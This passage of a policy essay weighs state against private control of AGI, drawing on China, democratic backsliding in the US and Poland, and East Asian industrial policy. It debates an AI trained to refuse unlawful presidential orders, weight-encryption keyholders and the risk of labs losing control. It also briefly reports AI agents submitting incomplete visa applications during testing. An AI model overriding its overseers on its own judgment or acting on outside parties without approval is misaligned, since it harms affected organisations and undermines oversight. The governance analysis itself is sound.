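The founders of AI companies fit that description well. But a founder who wants protection could accept a seat in the legislature, a state investor or a private promise from the ruler instead of demanding elections. Any of these would protect him without protecting anyone else.

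Arriola (2014), in *Financing Africa's democratic opposition*, explains how a ruler can stop business owners from funding the opposition. In many African countries, a presidential candidate needs endorsements from politicians of other ethnic groups, who want payment before the election because they don't trust promises. The president can pay them with public money. His opponents have to ask business owners for money, and those owners won't contribute if they depend on government-controlled banks that could cut off their credit.

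Cameroon and Kenya illustrate the difference. Cameroon's government had oil money and refused to reform its banks in the 1990s. Business owners lost access to credit and stayed allied with President Paul Biya, whose opponents remained divided. Kenya's government was short of cash and had to accept financial reforms. Business owners there gained other sources of credit and began to fund the opposition, which united and won the presidency in 2002. Arriola found that across sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2005, the number of commercial banks and the availability of private credit predicted opposition coalitions more consistently than electoral rules, ethnic divisions or the quality of democracy did. These are correlations, but Cameroon and Kenya make it plausible that business owners are freer to fund the opposition when the government doesn't control their credit.

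China is closer to Cameroon in this respect, since the state owns the largest banks and there is no legal opposition party to fund. AGI might strengthen the resemblance. A government that earned most of its revenue from an AGI it controlled would be like one with a very large oil field, and would have little reason to give business owners more freedom in return for taxes and investment.

### What Chinese business owners want

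Surveys give little sign that China's entrepreneurs want to restrain the Party. In *Capitalism without democracy*, Tsai used hundreds of interviews and a national survey to show that most business owners thought the system generally worked for them. They solved their problems through quiet arrangements with local officials, which gradually changed national policy without any organised campaign. Few favoured democracy, and many of those who did felt that the Party had deeply wronged them (Tsai's findings, summarised in Orton 2021, *Authoritarian Durability in China*).

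For *Allies of the State* (2010), Chen and Dickson surveyed 2,071 entrepreneurs in 2006 and 2007 in five coastal provinces with about 70% of China's private firms. Most favoured elections with several candidates under one-party rule, but not competition between parties or a right to demonstrate. Guiheux's review of the book notes that owners with loans from state banks were less inclined to support democracy, as Arriola's theory would predict. But owners of the largest firms were more inclined to support it, other things being equal, and Party membership made no clear difference. Support for the regime depended mostly on the owners' personal values and on whether they approved of its policies.

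A ruler who treated business badly could therefore lose that support, but the owners might not be able to act together. In an earlier survey by Dickson, summarised by Carnegie Endowment (2003), a slight majority of entrepreneurs said that business associations represented the government's views. Heberer writes in *Strategic Behavior of Private Entrepreneurs in China* that owners differ so much in background, industry and company size that they lack a common identity.

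Chen and Dickson carried out the 2006–07 survey with an official business federation, so some owners may have hidden critical opinions. The survey also predates Xi's crackdown on technology companies and the rise of frontier AI. The founders of AI labs are so few and so unusual that we can't learn much about them from a survey of ordinary manufacturers.

### How police contracts made AI companies more innovative

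Some firms profit from helping the regime suppress protest. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. Beraja and colleagues tested whether political control and AI innovation could strengthen each other. That would make AI an exception, because economists have usually expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, since inventors fear that the ruler will take what they build.

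"AI-tocracy" combines news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It identifies 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and counts the new software each one registered. The companies had won 28,023 contracts from police and other security agencies.

Beraja and colleagues' first result is that unrest led local police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, the number of security AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so they also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest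 but has no obvious direct connection to police budgets. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and less AI wouldn't show whether the technology worked. The study instead examined what happened when the weather favoured unrest. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Having both more AI and more high-resolution cameras cut the effect by half, while cameras alone didn't reduce it. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools didn't reduce it either, which suggests that better-run local governments don't explain the result. The one-quarter estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is only just distinguishable from zero.

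Firms also benefited. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Police contracts bring firms revenue and access to large amounts of government data, and they can use both to improve other products.

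Firms that won police contracts in restive places also made more products than firms that won other government contracts there. The gap was nearly 10 products in the simplest comparison but about four, with wide uncertainty, after adjusting for firm and contract size. Firms with police contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts didn't appear to suffer, so the police weren't merely moving innovation from one firm to another.

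The state got these firms' help without having to seize them. So in the terms of the earlier model, F moves closer to S, and private ownership protects people less even if k is low. The study can't show whether any company turned down a police contract on principle. But only 1,095 of the 7,837 companies ever won a government security contract, so the police could probably have replaced a company that refused.

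The effect may be weaker for AGI. Police video is very useful for training facial recognition but much less so for training a general-purpose model, which depends more on computing power and varied data. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. They also couldn't tell whether growth in facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

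### What happened to Ant Group

Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group had more bargaining power in 2020 than almost any other private company in China. Its Alipay service and Tencent's WeChat Pay together had more than 90% of the third-party payments market, according to Caixin Global's *Want a Loan?* (2020). Ant's consumer loans totaled 1.7 trillion yuan, or 21% of all short-term consumer lending by deposit-taking institutions, Daily Sabah reported. Ant was about to raise some $34 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest stock market listing ever.

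On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, spoke in Shanghai to an audience that included senior officials. He said that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On 2 November regulators summoned him and two Ant executives, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to begin. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi had made the decision himself.

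The regulators had reason to worry about Ant's lending. Banks and other investors funded about 98% of the loans Ant arranged, so they bore most of the risk while Ant took a large share of the interest. New draft rules would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of such loans themselves. But officials already knew how Ant made its money when they approved the listing, only days before the speech. The speech best explains the timing, though it probably doesn't explain all the rules that followed.

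Ma didn't appear in public again until January 2021. Beraja and colleagues write that he was detained, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position and told Ant to restructure as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Ant then paid a fine of about 7.1 billion yuan and offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at around $79 billion, a quarter of its expected value in 2020.

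Russia jailed Khodorkovsky and dismantled his company, Yukos. China did neither to Ma, but in July 2021 a Chinese court sentenced a less famous critic, Sun Dawu, to 18 years in prison. Sun owned a large farming business and had supported human rights lawyers. The founders of several technology companies, including ByteDance and the online retailer Pinduoduo, gave up their management posts in 2021.

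Officials later tried to win business owners back, as growth slowed and competition with the United States intensified. In July 2023 the Party and the government published 31 measures to support private companies. In February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with entrepreneurs that included Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A law to promote the private economy took effect that May. It provides for equal treatment and forbids arbitrary fines, but also reaffirms the Party's leadership.

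This is evidence that the Party needed private firms. It offered them money, status and better treatment, but not the freedom to criticise its policies as Ma had done. It made these offers because it wanted jobs, investment and new technology, all of which a ruler with an AGI might be able to get without the entrepreneurs.

### What might survive of a firm's independence?

A private AI firm in an autocracy might keep the power to refuse, which would lower k directly. The evidence for this from China is weak. Alibaba and Tencent resisted the central bank, but Ant gave way quickly once Xi was reportedly involved, despite its size and popularity. An order to hand over an AGI would almost certainly come from the ruler.

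A firm is more likely to gain a delay before the state takes full control. The credit-data dispute lasted years, and even Ant's restructuring took more than two. A delay is valuable if something might change in the meantime. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the ruler dies, loses office or agrees to share control of the AGI. A two-year delay would give a 19% chance that one of these happens first. A ten-day delay, about as long as the gap between Ma's speech and the halted listing, would give only a 0.3% chance. The more a ruler wants something, the shorter the delay is likely to be. Even if the ruler died or lost office, the most likely successor would be another autocrat. The firm might also use the delay to become powerful enough to seize control itself.

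Private ownership might also preserve a business class that could support democracy later. Arriola's work shows that business money can matter where owners have their own sources of credit and there is an opposition to fund. China currently lacks both, and the surveys suggest that most owners haven't wanted to challenge the Party. That could change over decades, especially if the Party harmed their interests. But a ruler could use AGI to entrench himself much faster, so this is only a weak reason to prefer private control of AGI, though a better reason to keep the rest of the economy private.

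### The costs of having several labs

The danger of a race could outweigh the benefit of even a useful delay. Several competing labs have more chances to make a serious mistake, and each has a reason to test its systems less. As an invented example, suppose each lab has an independent 2% chance of losing control of an AGI. With five labs, the chance that at least one loses control is 9.6%. If both disasters are equally bad, that increase of 0.076 is more than twice the 0.03 advantage of private control in the earlier autocracy example.

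A state project wouldn't necessarily be safer. It might race against the United States, and its managers might hide failed tests from the ruler. If haste and secrecy raised its risk of losing control to 8%, the five private labs would add only 1.6 percentage points to that risk, and private control would be slightly less risky overall.

Competing firms also have commercial reasons to spread their technology. Chinese labs give away strong models, and Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts helped companies start exporting. Grey and Segerie warn that surveillance technology developed for political control at home also reaches foreign governments. A firm that does nothing to restrain its own ruler may therefore help other rulers stay in power.

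These costs depend on the number of labs, while the benefits depend on whether the labs can act independently. Labs that compete hard but all obey the same ruler would bring the dangers of a race without restraining him much. A single private lab would avoid most of the domestic race, but the ruler could watch it more easily and would have only one company to take over.

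## What changes when a democracy erodes?

A country may decide who should control AGI while it is a liberal democracy, and that decision may still apply after it has stopped being one. Democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and rights by an elected government, can remove the checks that made government ownership look safe without anyone reconsidering who should own AGI.

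### How lawful steps remove checks

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo observed in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that open coups and crude election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War. Elected leaders now more often use what she calls executive aggrandizement, in which they weaken the checks on their power one at a time, usually through legislation, referendums or court rulings. Because they do this gradually and never suspend the constitution, their opponents have no single outrage to rally against.

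In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele describes an autocratic legalist as a leader who wins an election, then uses the majority to rewrite the rules so that his later steps are legal. Scheppele has called the result a "Frankenstate" because it combines rules that each work tolerably in some respectable democracy.

In Poland, for example, after the Law and Justice party won power in 2015, parliament merged the offices of justice minister and chief prosecutor, roles that the American attorney general also roughly combines. It gave itself the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges, a change for which the government cited Spain as a precedent. It also ended competitive recruitment for senior civil servants and elected its own judges to three constitutional court seats that the previous parliament had lawfully filled. The ruling party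 then had a strong influence over who was prosecuted, who heard the case and who reviewed the law.

### Why state control could outlast the checks on it

Suppose Congress gives an AGI to a federal agency because judges, congressional committees and inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs) will supervise it. These overseers can all weaken within a few years while the agency keeps the AGI. To take it back, Congress would probably need to pass a new law, which the president could veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

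Polish voters removed Law and Justice from government in 2023, but the new government lacked the votes to override presidential vetoes. Nord and colleagues still rated Polish democracy in 2025 below its 2015 level. If the old government had left an AGI loyal to its own appointees, repairing democracy would have been even harder, and the election might have gone differently.

Private control has one advantage when a democracy erodes, because a president has to demand or seize a company's AGI before using it, and the company can challenge that in court. If the state already controls the AGI, the president only has to ignore the rules for using it, perhaps inside a classified programme.

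The invented figures used earlier can show how much erosion the case for state control can bear. They gave state control a risk of 0.05 in a liberal democracy and 0.25 in an eroding one, against 0.074 and 0.175 for private control. Let p be the chance that the country erodes while the AGI is in use:

State risk = 0.05 + 0.20p

Private risk = 0.074 + 0.101p

State and private control are equally risky when p, the chance of erosion, is about 0.24. Above that, private control is safer. If the chance of erosion were 5% a year, the cumulative chance would pass 0.24 in the sixth year.

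This treats p as independent of who holds the AGI, which probably understates the risk of state control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence because it would defeat any rival's military. The paper argues that a system powerful enough to do that would also give its controllers more power at home than democratic checks could probably contain. A race would also favour speed and secrecy, leaving little room for public input. This argument depends on a very large and sudden military advantage, and it would be weaker if AGI spread gradually through the economy.

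### How two indices rate the United States

V-Dem downgraded the United States to an electoral democracy after more than 50 years as a liberal democracy. In one year, the country fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and equality before the law. The table gives the scores that Nord and colleagues report from before the decline and for 2025.

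| Measure | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive (0–1) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law (0–1) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression (0–1) | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Oversight of the executive (0–4) | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Legislature investigates in practice (0–4) | 3.7 | 2.3 |

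US scores for the conduct of elections hardly changed, but V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 scores still describe the 2024 election. Nord and colleagues calculate that a democratic decline as large as the one in the United States took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Narendra Modi about a decade in India. They also report that Trump issued 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all of them minor. Trump dismissed inspectors general at at least 17 agencies, and more than 300,000 federal employees left the government.

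*Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), by Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy, is milder. It still rates the United States "Free", with 81 points out of 100, down from 84. That was the country's lowest score since the first assessment, which covered 1972, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*. Freedom House found that only one other free country fell as far in 2025. The two indices differ partly because Freedom House adds up points from a long checklist, much of which a president can't change in a year, while V-Dem's index gives more weight to checks on the executive.

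Both indices depend on people's judgement, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that this might exaggerate backsliding. They looked at facts that need little interpretation, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts might have just become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that they found no sign of such a drift in their data, and that simple counts miss the subtle methods modern autocrats use. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one unusually harsh expert, but not for a bias that all the experts share, and American academics lean left. For the United States in 2025, however, the dismissals and the thin legislative record also suggest a decline, so it seems clear that democracy there has weakened, though less certain by how much.

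For an AI company, which checks weakened matters more than the overall decline. Congressional oversight collapsed, but judicial constraints weakened only slightly, and Anthropic could still sue the government and win in one of two courts. The risk from state control, S, may therefore have risen more than k. But V-Dem's scores for access to justice and predictable law enforcement also fell, and both bear on whether a firm can safely refuse government demands.

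Some of this may reverse. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported after the November 2026 midterms that the new Democratic majorities would probably investigate technology companies' dealings with the administration. Those investigations would restore some oversight, though the companies might then have to please congressional Democrats as well as the administration.

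### Public stakes without nationalisation

An American president can make a company's executives want to please him even if the government doesn't own the company. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House and kept his job. Two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government 9.9% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By the end of the year the shares were worth far more than the government had paid.

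The deal had a policy reason, since Intel is the main American-owned maker of advanced processors. But Congress had created the grants without requiring shares in return, and officials said at the time that they didn't plan to seek shares in Micron or TSMC, which were expanding their American investments. A general rule announced in advance would have looked less like singling out one company for favour or punishment.

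Unlike the government's Intel stake, which is passive on paper, the golden share it took in U.S. Steel in June 2025 lets the holder veto plant closures and moves of production abroad. The company's charter gives those powers to Trump or his designee while he is president, and then to two government departments. A similar share in an AI lab could give one person a veto over where the lab's models run, without the government buying any ordinary shares.

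OpenAI may be the next case. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, writes that the company has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its equity so that citizens share in the profits. No terms had been published as of July 2026. A 5% holding without votes would give the government no formal control. Kalash worries more that it would give OpenAI political protection, because a government that owns part of a company may be slower to investigate it or break it up. He would put any such stake in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes, and bar its use to shield the company from antitrust or liability law. These rules are sensible, but a president with a compliant Congress could change them.

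### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to see that problems are fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government doesn't appoint the auditors or set a common test.

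These commitments look like ordinary safety policy, and they are the same for every signatory. The risk of favouritism comes from enforcement. If a company breaks the accord, the president can overlook it or denounce it as he likes, whereas a regulator working from a statute would have to explain why it penalised one company and spared another. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, which would reduce the president's discretion.

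Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator that Congress designed to be independent of the president. Hegseth is a member. The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report to Trump and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

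By mid-October the Force had held its first meeting, adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force is also considering whether to make labs report security incidents. During testing, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. "We immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat, Clayton says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The instruction was reasonable, but it also shows how an official can direct a lab without a law that a judge could interpret.

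The executive branch is also learning about the labs' work earlier. A June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials need this access to prepare for cyberattacks, but it would also help a president who planned to take over an AGI.

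On 5 November the Justice Department added its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and companies engaged in fraud. Prosecutors have good reason to pursue all three. But in an eroding democracy, a government with a broad mandate to investigate AI companies could use it to punish disloyal ones, as Russia used tax law to punish Yukos.

### Musk's break with the president

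Elon Musk, who owns large parts of SpaceX, Tesla and the AI developer xAI, spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. In January 2025 he took a temporary government post leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut staff and cancelled contracts across agencies, including some that regulated his companies. He left at the end of May.

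On 5 June the two men fell out publicly over a tax and spending bill. Trump suggested cancelling the contracts of Musk's companies, and Tesla's shares fell 14% that day. Musk said SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, which NASA needed to carry astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. That month the Pentagon offered xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which suggests that the offer reflected policy more than favour. Musk attended a White House dinner in November 2025 and signed the accord alongside Trump in September 2026.

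Musk lost his influence inside the government within weeks, so his money gave him no lasting control over it. SpaceX apparently kept its contracts because nobody else could do the work. Officials likewise seem to have returned to Anthropic, which they had excluded, because of its Mythos model.

### Should the government take over the AI companies?

Calls for public ownership have come mainly from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, goes further and would take them without paying. He argues that a handful of owners already hold a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public can't see inside the labs or trust what their leaders say. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid", but he was soon back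 in charge. Ackerman sees the issue as one of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act to take control.

Ackerman is right that private owners answer to almost nobody outside their companies. But the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, not to the public, and confiscation without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment, so it could succeed only if the courts had stopped enforcing that amendment. He also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and using a defence law to take them over could complete that process.

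In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both nationalisation and "soft" forms of control such as equity stakes. He mostly fears that officials would choose which companies and applications succeed, harming innovation and free speech. He prefers general taxes and regulation. The stronger objection for AGI is that state control gives the system to whoever wins the next election, or to an incumbent who loses it and refuses to leave. A voter who trusts the present government with AGI is also trusting every later one, including any they strongly oppose.

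Advocates and opponents of nationalising AGI each have a better case against the other side's preferred owner than for their own. Advocates assume that the state will keep answering to the public, while opponents assume that private firms will stay independent of the state. Democratic erosion weakens the first assumption more than the second, because a company can keep some independence if its revenue doesn't depend on the government and it can still challenge the government in court. Under those conditions, erosion favours regulated private control over nationalisation, but not if the company has already become the president's partner.

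### Which safeguards might survive?

Buying AI from several suppliers protects a government against hidden loyalties, but it also lets a president turn to whichever supplier complies, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic refused. Companies with large private revenues can refuse for longer, though they still need federal approval for things like mergers and chip exports.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) found problems with both centralised and divided control of AI systems. It compared six systems from design to use, including Israel's Lavender targeting system, a policing platform in China and Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States. Systems run by the executive, especially in the security services and military, often escaped formal oversight. Fragmented systems spread responsibility so widely that nobody was accountable. Six cases, chosen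 partly because public information about them existed, can't show how common either problem is, but they suggest that dividing control within the state helps only if each participant can stop a misuse.

An AGI's parameters could be encrypted so that nobody could retrain it without the consent of, say, five of seven keyholders chosen by Congress, the courts, the states and the developer. Trump's removal of the inspectors general shows the risk of choosing keyholders whom the president can dismiss. Someone would also have to make sure that no unencrypted copy existed.

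Courts have held up better than Congress in the United States, but V-Dem's scores for the government's compliance with them have fallen. A president can also obey a ruling and then turn to a different law, as Trump did when he imposed a new 10% global tariff after the Supreme Court limited his tariffs in early 2026. Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic within a month, which is fast for a court but could be too slow if an AGI is already writing code or operating weapons.

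Federalism gives states their own police, judges and election officials, none of whom the president appoints. States can also regulate AI companies. A December 2025 executive order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI innovation, is meant to protect the companies from differing state laws, but an order can't repeal those laws by itself. Shared technology can still weaken the separation between levels of government. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched Flock's national camera network for federal immigration officers. The states' formal independence would mean much less if they all rented the same federal AGI.

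The last safeguard is an AI trained to refuse unlawful orders, even from a president. It would be most useful against a sudden, obvious crime, such as an order to arrest Congress, when it could refuse in place of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise have done so. It would have much more trouble resisting autocratic legalism, in which the leader changes the law first or has his own lawyers declare the order legal. Developers could train the system to follow independent courts over government lawyers, but it would then have to judge whether a court was still independent, and few people would want an AI to decide that alone.

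The government's exclusion of Anthropic suggests that it may not accept such a system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June memorandum about national security AI describes a chain of command running from the people through the elected president to the soldier. Even if the military accepted the system, its refusals would last only until someone retrained it, so this safeguard also depends on the keyholders.

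## What do East Asia's state-guided democracies show?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have had close ties between government and technology companies for decades. In the United States such ties are fairly new, so they can look like part of the country's democratic decline. South Korea and Taiwan built theirs under dictatorships and kept many of them after becoming democracies. V-Dem now classes all three as liberal democracies, so they can help show whether a state that guides companies must also be able to command them.

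### The developmental state

*MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (Johnson, 1982) studied Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and called Japan a developmental state. Such a state chooses industries it wants the country to have and helps private companies build them, whereas a regulatory state, such as the United States, mainly sets the rules of competition.

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, could guide companies without owning them. For about two decades after 1950, no foreign technology could enter the country without its approval. Large companies also depended on loans, supplying only about 16% of their own capital in 1972, compared with roughly half in the United States. The banks that lent to them relied on the central bank, which Johnson describes as essentially an arm of the finance ministry.

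Companies did sometimes refuse. In 1965 Sumitomo Metals rejected an instruction to cut steel output, but it gave way after MITI threatened to limit its imports of coking coal. In 1969 Mitsubishi announced a car venture with Chrysler, which upset MITI's plan to merge Japan's carmakers into two groups, and the ministry eventually accepted the venture. Such revolts were rare, according to Johnson. An AI lab that needed official permission to import chips would be closer to Sumitomo's position than to Mitsubishi's.

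The sociologist Peter Evans used the term "embedded autonomy" to explain why officials with so much power didn't just sell favours. The officials knew business owners well enough to learn what companies could do and win their cooperation. But ministries recruited officials on merit and offered them long careers, which gave them reasons to be loyal to the ministry rather than to a company. In the 1950s Taiwan's government supplied textile mills with cotton and working capital, bought everything they made and restricted imports. It then gradually exposed the mills to competition, which their owners probably wouldn't have chosen.

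Embedded autonomy therefore keeps the firm capture probability, j, low. It doesn't necessarily lower k, because companies may also be unable to refuse the demands of a ministry they can't capture.

A developmental state could also handle AI safety badly. Johnson found that such states pursue an agreed goal well but are slow to respond to harms outside it. Japan kept up rapid industrial growth long after its serious pollution was common knowledge, though once it made pollution a priority, it dealt with the problem more effectively than the United States did. A government determined to catch up in AI might likewise neglect safety until after an accident, which would be too late if the accident were irreversible.

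### How South Korea broke up Kukje

In 1985 South Korea's president was Chun Doo-hwan, a former general whose government controlled the banks. Kukje was the country's seventh-largest business group, with 38,800 employees. *Legal Change in Post-Authoritarian South Korea* (Kim, 2003) describes how the government dismantled the group in under three months.

In December 1984 the finance ministry cut off an important source of short-term loans for the Kukje group. On 7 February 1985 Chun approved a plan to divide the group among other companies. Kukje's main creditor, Korea First Bank, didn't know about the plan until 21 February, when its staff learned from a press release supplied by the ministry that the bank was breaking up the group.

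Kukje's founder, Yang Jung-mo, thought he had offended Chun by giving too little to favoured foundations and arriving late at a presidential dinner because of a snowstorm. Just as Yukos had in fact avoided tax, Kukje was in financial trouble, with debts of about eight times its equity. But the government bypassed normal insolvency procedures and gave the buyers generous terms. One buyer, Hanil, had 100 billion won of debt forgiven.

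Yang took his case to the new Constitutional Court in 1989, after South Korea had become a democracy. In July 1993 the court ruled that the finance minister had acted without any legal basis and violated Yang's freedom of enterprise and right to equality. The Constitutional Court's *Case on the Dissolution of Kukje Group* (1993) also reports that he recovered little. In 1994 another court refused to make Hanil return shares, because the government's wrongdoing didn't invalidate a contract between private parties. But Korea First Bank had to return 1.3 million shares in a finance company to their previous owner, who had handed them over under duress.

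Redress after eight years would be almost worthless to the owner of an AGI, though the ruling may have deterred later governments. Even after the ruling, the state can lawfully take over a company, because Article 126 of South Korea's constitution allows nationalisation or state management if a law provides for it to meet urgent needs of national defence or the economy. As in the American steel case, the legislature could pass such a law if it feared a rival's AGI.

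### Samsung and President Park

Evans noticed that successful industrial policy can weaken the state, because companies that have grown rich and found foreign partners need officials less. By 2015 Samsung, South Korea's largest business group, was in a much stronger position than Kukje had been.

That July, shareholders voted on a merger of two Samsung companies that would strengthen the control of Lee Jae-yong, the founder's grandson. About 69.5% of the votes cast were in favour, just above the required two-thirds. The National Pension Service, a public fund that owned about 11% of one of the companies, voted yes. Courts later jailed the former health minister who had pressed it to do so.

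Samsung had paid for horses and other support that benefited Choi Soon-sil, a close friend of President Park Geun-hye. After mass protests, the National Assembly impeached Park in December 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her three months later. In January 2021 a court sentenced Samsung's Lee Jae-yong to two and a half years in prison for paying about 8.7 billion won (nearly $8 million) in bribes.

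Judges disagreed about who had controlled whom. An appeals court had freed Lee Jae-yong in 2018, reasoning that he had given in to pressure from President Park. The court that jailed him in 2021 found that he had paid willingly and wanted her help in taking over the group. When the Constitutional Court removed Park, it also found that she had violated companies' property rights and freedom to manage their affairs by making them fund two foundations linked to Choi.

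Both accounts may be partly right. Park could pressure Samsung because it wanted her help, and Samsung could seek that help because she had influence over decisions such as the pension fund's vote. So k and j can rise together, and a president and an owner who each have something the other wants may run an AI system as partners.

President Yoon Suk Yeol pardoned Lee Jae-yong, one of South Korea's most powerful business owners, in August 2022, and Yoon's government said the economy needed Lee. His importance to the economy helped undo part of the punishment the courts had imposed. The country would find it even harder to do without an owner who controlled an AGI.

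### What governments get from their AI and chip partnerships

South Korea runs its main AI programme as a contest. The programme aims to reach at least 95% of the leading models' performance, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The science ministry chose five teams in 2025 and eliminated two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. Naver had adapted foreign models, although the rules required teams to train their own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*.

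A start-up called Motif took one of the empty places, but the ministry eliminated it in August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif's model had scored 47 on an international index of AI performance, while the other three companies' models scored between 31 and 37. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria.

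The ministry had given benchmarks 40 of the 100 points and experts and users the other 60, and it said Motif was weaker on practical use. This judgement may have been fair, but it shows how much influence officials have when they choose the criteria.

The surviving teams were to receive about 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips, either each or in total, in the second half of 2026, up from about 768, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Even 1,000 chips each would be few for a frontier lab. DeepSeek's planned data centre would have at least 160,000 Huawei chips, though these are less powerful than Nvidia's.

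*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to pick two finalists in its sovereign model contest in February 2027 and start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion). Officials have considered creating a special company for frontier AI but hadn't decided by the end of September. If the state owned shares in that company, it could get votes and board seats, which would give it much more control than the contest does.

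Japan has negotiated more explicit rights over Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips. In February 2026 the government paid 100 billion yen for a 40% stake but took 11.5% of the votes and a golden share that lets it veto important decisions, according to Japan Today's *Japanese gov't owns 11% voting rights in Rapidus*. It invested another 150 billion yen in June, after which it could take up to 60% of the votes if Rapidus got into financial trouble. Nation Thailand's *Japan boosts Rapidus funding to spur advanced chip production* reports that the limit on the government's votes in normal times is meant to keep it out of management.

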